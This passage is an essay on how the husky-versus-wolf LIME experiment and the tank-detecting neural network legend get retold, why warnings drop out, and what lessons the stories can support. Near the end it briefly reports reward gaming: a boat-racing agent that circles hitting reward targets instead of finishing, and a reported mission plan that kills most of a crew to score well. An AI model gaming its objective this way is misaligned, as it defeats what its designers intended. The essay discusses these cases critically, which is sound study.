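Ribeiro and colleagues posted their paper in February 2016, and by June 2017 Evgeniy Nikolaychuk had retold the experiment as an accident in an article. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes the article, which describes a neural network that was meant to distinguish dogs from wolves but learned to detect snow and grass. "Obviously, the network learned incorrectly," Nikolaychuk writes, and then asks what would happen with a dog on snow and a wolf on grass. Ribeiro and colleagues had tested almost exactly that with two of the photographs they showed to students.

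Branwen traced the example to the 2016 paper and concluded that Nikolaychuk had misremembered it. But a reader could also have picked up the accidental version from talks by Sameer Singh, one of the paper's authors. The University of California, Irvine, where Singh was an assistant professor, published a report of one talk. According to the report, one of his students made the classifier in a few hours and it "seemed to work—at first", until Singh showed that it was only recognising snow. The report doesn't mention that anyone wanted the classifier to fail, but Singh may have explained this and the writer may have left it out. The report doesn't strictly contradict the paper, since a student could have built a bad classifier on purpose in a few hours.

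*Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, a set of lecture slides by Singh, begins with a person deciding whether to adopt an animal that may be a husky or a wolf. The slides show the classifier's predictions under the words "Only 1 mistake!" and later, after introducing LIME, add "We've built a great snow detector…". This is literally true, because the researchers had set out to build one, but an audience that doesn't know this will take it as an admission of failure. The text on the slides doesn't mention how the researchers chose the photographs, though Singh may have explained it aloud.

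| | Paper, 2016 | UCI's report | Singh's slides | Nikolaychuk, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who built the classifier | the authors | one of Singh's students | "we" | not stated |
| Built to fail | yes | not mentioned | not mentioned | no, it "learned incorrectly" |
| Mistakes on display | two in ten | none described | one | none |
| Background of the huskies or dogs | no snow | no snow | not stated | grass |

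The purpose of the experiment is easily lost in retelling because a speaker who starts by explaining that the classifier is faulty gives away what the explanations would reveal. Branwen jokes that in another 25 years, students may hear about ecologists who trained a network to count wolves.

### Why the tank story keeps some of its warnings

Tellers of the tank story sometimes drop the warning too, yet the later versions are no more credulous than the early ones.

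Warnings can get lost all the time without disappearing, as long as some people put them back. Suppose that a teller who heard the story with a warning drops it one time in five. If nobody ever restored it, 33% of versions would still have a warning after five retellings and 11% after ten. Now suppose that 30% of tellers who heard no warning add one, perhaps because the story sounds too neat. If q is the share of versions with a warning, losses and additions balance when

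0.2q = 0.3(1 − q),

which gives q = 60%, however many times people retell the story. These rates are invented, but they show why a story that makes people suspicious can stay doubtful for decades. The husky story gives listeners less reason to check, because it sounds plausible and comes with a real paper.

A retelling can also keep the warning while adding to the story. SANN's *Tanks A Lot!*, a tutorial for a neural network programming library, calls the tale an "urban myth" about research in the Reagan era. In this version, the network later mistakes trees and wildlife for the enemy on a simulated battlefield. The tutorial adds that the "AI winter", when funding dried up, came soon after, which makes the joke sound like part of the field's history.

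One odd retelling is the AI Incident Database's entry *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*. It describes the story as "potentially apocryphal", but the database's standard form has fields for who was responsible and who was harmed. There, the entry alleges that the United States government developed and deployed an AI system that harmed the United States government. An automatic classification files the case under AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, and places the risk before deployment, although the entry alleges that the government deployed the system.

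The entry dates the incident to 20 September 2011. In Branwen's collection, this is the date of a comment by Thom Blake, who had heard the story in a computer ethics class and at academic conferences, and considered it "probably apocryphal". The database therefore seems to have used the date of the comment as the date of the incident.

None of the three reports attached to the entry is a first-hand account. The first is Branwen's essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which argues that the event probably never happened, but the database's copy leaves out the tellers' names and starts with Minsky's confident version. The excerpt from the second report is about a spaceflight simulation. The third, AI Incident Database (2022), lists entries that the database's editors had removed from the incidents, including a neural network's Christmas carols, which were real but only meant to be funny.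 It also lists the tank story as a candidate for removal because the story "may be apocryphal", but the database still listed the story as an incident in 2026.

Scholars often cite a debunking as support for the myth it debunks. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (Letrud and Hernes, 2019) examined 613 articles that cited three publications exposing scientific myths. Of these articles, 468 (76%) affirmed the myth and only 40 rejected it. Letrud and Hernes warn that criticising a widespread misconception may help to spread it.

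### What makes the stories easy to pass on

Both stories take less than a minute to tell and end with a discovery the listener could have made. Anyone can tell sun from cloud or notice snow without knowing what a weight or a perceptron is. Someone explaining the pneumonia classifier, by contrast, has to mention two hospitals, their different rates of disease and an unexpected drop in a score.

The story also makes the experts look foolish, which Kaufman thinks is part of its appeal. In Whitby's version, the young researchers expect a Nobel Prize while the older ones suspect that something has gone wrong. The army's involvement makes the project sound important and expensive, and listeners have a reason not to expect names because the army is known for secrecy. Someone retelling the story who forgets the weather or the number of photographs can make up new details without damaging the plot.

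These features match the usual description of an urban legend. *Urban Legends and Paranormal Beliefs* defines urban legends as widely circulated, unverified accounts of rare or bizarre events that convey a warning. They are typically meant to provoke a strong reaction such as horror, revulsion or humour, and they resurface even after people have refuted them.

Even after controlling for factors such as truth, Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001) found that people were more willing to pass on stories that disgusted them more. In a second study, they varied the amount of disgust in the same legends, and people preferred to pass on the most disgusting versions. Their paper, *Emotional Selection in Memes*, contrasts this emotional selection with "informational selection", in which a story spreads because it is true or has a useful moral. Heath said in Stanford Magazine's *Legendary Subjects* that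 legends survive "not because they're true, but because they punch emotional buttons".

Neither the husky story nor the tank story is disgusting, so this research applies to them only by analogy. Amusement at the experts' embarrassment would have to take the place of disgust. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, negative emotional information and information about survival had an advantage when people passed stories on, but positive emotional information did not. It is unclear whether a joke at somebody's expense counts as positive or negative. Prestige may also have helped when the teller was Minsky or Dreyfus.

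Stubbersfield, Flynn and Tehrani (2017) review five kinds of content that may help a narrative spread: emotion, survival, social information, confirmation of stereotypes, and slightly counterintuitive ideas. The tank story has something of each, including an enemy, embarrassed researchers, a wasteful Pentagon, and a machine that succeeds by ignoring the tanks. The husky story has less danger, but Singh adds some by asking whether to adopt the animal.

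However, finding a match for every item on such a list is easy and doesn't show which feature matters. *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’*, a paper on storytelling in science communication, describes an experiment in which people recalled survival information better than other content, but social information had a stronger effect. If that holds here, the researchers' embarrassment makes the story more memorable than the tanks do.

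### How listeners lose the warning

The "sleeper effect" in psychology may explain why people remember a story but not the doubt attached to it. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warnings on fake news, describes the effect. Someone hears a persuasive message, then gets a reason to disbelieve it. Over time they stop connecting the two, and the message becomes persuasive again. A student might similarly remember the sunny photographs long after forgetting that the lecturer called the tale a legend.

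Forgetting the source could have a similar effect. *The Trajectory of Truth* describes one account in which people remember a statement but forget where they heard it, and then credit it to a more reliable source. If so, repeated statements should gain credibility over time. But the rival accounts, which explain the effect of repetition by how familiar or easy to process a statement feels, predict that the effect weakens over time.

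The effect of repetition is better established. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for small studies with inflated results, people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about 0.37 standard deviations, a small effect. Most of the studies used short statements, such as trivia or headlines, rather than stories with a plot.

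The wording of a warning seems to matter. Ye and colleagues cite work in which marking a claim as "disputed" had little impact, while marking it as "false" eliminated the effect of repetition. "This might be apocryphal" is closer to "disputed" than to "false". A teacher can't honestly call the tank story false, because nobody has disproved it, but can accurately say that "nobody has found any evidence that this happened", which is harder to ignore than "this might be apocryphal".

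It seems useful to repeat the tank story when correcting it. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, people read invented news reports that later retracted a claim. The claim still influenced their conclusions, but when the correction reminded them of what the original report had said, it influenced them significantly less and they remembered the retraction better.

Forgetting can't explain every missing warning. Only one of Dreyfus's two 1992 texts uses the word "legend", probably because of an editing choice. Singh certainly knew why he and his colleagues had built the husky classifier. In such cases, the warning may have been left out because the passage read better without it.

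### One plot, several morals

Dreyfus and his brother call the tank network's behaviour "creative but unintelligent generalization". They think the network may have generalised after all, using a different definition of what the pictures had in common. They conclude that to generalise as people do, a network must resemble the human brain in its size, architecture and socialisation, among other things. In his book, Dreyfus requires only that it share our common sense.

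The story supports their point that examples alone may not single out the intended category. It doesn't show that only a humanlike network could learn to recognise tanks. A person who saw the two sets of pictures without being told to look for tanks might also sort them by weather, and photographs of tanks under cloud and empty woods in sunshine would rule out weather as a cue for any network. Dreyfus could reply that somebody has to think of clouds first, which takes common sense. But the photographer can supply that common sense, and Dietterich's advice to randomise works even when nobody has thought of the clouds.

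Fraser uses the same plot to argue that a trained network with more than a few dozen neurons is "virtually impossible to analyze and understand". He adds that investors are reluctant to trust their money to such a system. In his version, the researchers take a long time to find the fault because the network is opaque, but the opacity doesn't cause the failure. A transparent rule based on brightness would have done just as badly on the Pentagon's photographs. The researchers also find the fault by looking at the pictures, without having to understand the network.

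Goodacre and colleagues cite the rule "garbage in—garbage out" and advise researchers to choose training and test sets that cover the relevant variation. This moral fits the story best, because the choice of photographs caused the failure.

Yudkowsky sees in the story a fundamental problem of supervised learning (training on labelled examples) and of artificial intelligence as a whole. The labelled photographs fit both "tank" and "cloudy day", and the story illustrates this ambiguity even if nobody ever took the photographs. Extending the point to all of artificial intelligence needs a separate argument, because a few more photographs would solve the problem in the story. Suitable examples may be much harder to find for a goal that is difficult to show in photographs.

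Ribeiro and colleagues told the husky story to show that explanations help people decide when not to trust a classifier. The evidence supports this when the shortcut is large and visible, but much less when it is unfamiliar or hard to see.

Some people draw conclusions from the tank story that it can't support. In a book about God and the mind, Dennis Polis uses it to argue that training a neural network is "mindless" and that such networks don't explain awareness. We would learn no more about awareness from a network that recognised tanks perfectly than from one that recognised clouds.

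Poggio told the story to The New York Times for an article about a disputed study in which a program predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs. The parable was a good reason to ask whether the two groups had posted different kinds of pictures, but not evidence that the program had used such a difference. Michal Kosinski, who co-wrote the study, said the researchers had gone to great lengths to rule this out. Readers who take the parable for a real precedent may think the suspicion is better supported than it is.

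### Whether the truth of the story matters

Fraser writes that the tank story "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter", because it illustrates the problem so well. Yudkowsky also tells it as a parable "which might or might not be fact". They are right if the purpose is to show that two rules can fit the same photographs, since an invented story can show that too. But the story can't show how often networks fail, or that an army once wasted its money, unless it really happened.

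Branwen thinks people should stop telling the tank story, partly because they already compare artificial intelligence too often with fiction, such as the *Terminator* films. Branwen also objects that a myth doesn't show how common or serious biased data are, and doesn't help researchers who need real cases to test tools such as LIME on.

A single true case, such as Dietterich's insects, doesn't show how common the problem is any more than the tank legend does. But with a real case, students can ask what the classifier scored and how much its score dropped on new data. The drop is usually smaller than in the legend, so the fault is harder to notice.

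Branwen has a related worry that the story encourages complacency, because it suggests that neural networks are toys that fail in obvious, funny ways anyone can diagnose by comparing photographs. Branwen is more troubled by adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network that otherwise works well. In a 2017 discussion of *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, Branwen argued that dataset bias tends to become obvious as soon as people apply the system, and that the worst result is generally wasted time.

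That reply relies on the most misleading part of the tank story, its quick and unmistakable failure, whereas missed cases of pneumonia can go unnoticed. Another participant argued, on the other side, that playing down the limits of neural networks would encourage people who sell "snake oil". Neither side offered evidence of how the story affects people who hear it.

Branwen's last objection is that the story distracts from badly specified objectives. In one of Branwen's examples, a program learning a boat-racing game earned rewards for hitting targets along the course. It went round in circles hitting targets and never finished the race. More data wouldn't fix this, because the reward itself is wrong, and a better learning algorithm would only maximize that reward more effectively.

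Readers on Hacker News replied that teachers can tell more than one story. One of them also noticed that an item on Branwen's list of better examples closely resembled the tank story: an image classifier got the labels from where the pictures were stored on a hard drive. Another reader answered that the programmer had reported this as his own experience. A firsthand report is a good reason to prefer the example, but the failure is still the same kind as in the tank story.

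The two problems overlap, because in both the system gets a good score without doing what its makers wanted. The tank story can therefore introduce the problem of bad objectives, if the teacher explains that better photographs would fix the tank classifier's problem but not a bad objective. The examples offered as replacements need checking too. Branwen's list includes a plan for a Mars mission that kills two thirds of the crew so that the survivor lasts as long as possible, but the only source given is a username. The spaceflight report in the AI Incident Database appears to be the same story, told about somebody else's team.

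One defence of the tank story is that it may have taught people to avoid the mistake it describes. A Hacker News reader argued that such naive mistakes were unsurprisingly hard to find because students had been hearing the story for decades. This could be partly true, since mistakes that people avoid leave no record. But Dietterich's group made the mistake anyway, and in 2020, 28 years after Dreyfus printed the story, many COVID-19 researchers combined images from separate sources. Knowing the story may be more useful for recognising the mistake afterwards than for preventing it.

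The discussion also showed how easily people learn the wrong lesson. One reader thought the story warned against overfitting, and Branwen corrected this. Another had believed the story until that day because a professor who believed it had taught it as fact. This reader was happy for people to keep telling it as a parable, but not as a true story without a reliable source. That seems the better policy, provided the teacher also explains why the held-out test didn't reveal the fault and uses real cases to show how much performance classifiers lose.

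### What a truthful version would say

An accurate version of the husky story needs only a few sentences:

In 2016, three researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to test LIME, a method for explaining predictions. In the 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier called an animal a wolf when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. Students looked at its predictions, and more of them named the snow or background after seeing LIME's explanations than before, although the experiment had no control group.

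The tank story can be just as short:

In an old story that nobody has traced to a real project, an army trains a network to find tanks. All the photographs with tanks show sunny days and all the others show cloudy ones, so the network can pass a test on held-out photographs by recognising the weather. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered suggesting at a talk in the 1960s that a real network might be doing this, but no known record shows that anyone checked.

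A teacher who wants to keep the surprise in the husky story can show the ten predictions first, ask the class whether they trust the classifier, and then show the explanations. As a second surprise, the teacher can end by revealing that the researchers planned it all.
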